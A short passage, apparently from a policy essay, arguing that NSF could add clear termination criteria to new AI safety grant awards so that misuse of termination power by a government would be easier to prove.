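Besides taking time and money, these formal protections give the decision-maker another reason to let a weak project continue, unless continuing a project that meets the termination criterion also requires a written explanation.

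Grant terms cannot fully protect grantees from a government willing to ignore them, particularly if a court takes more than a year to respond. But clear criteria for ending a grant would make misuse easier to prove. NSF could add them to new AI safety awards now, because the current rule already lets an agency end a grant on grounds stated clearly in the award.
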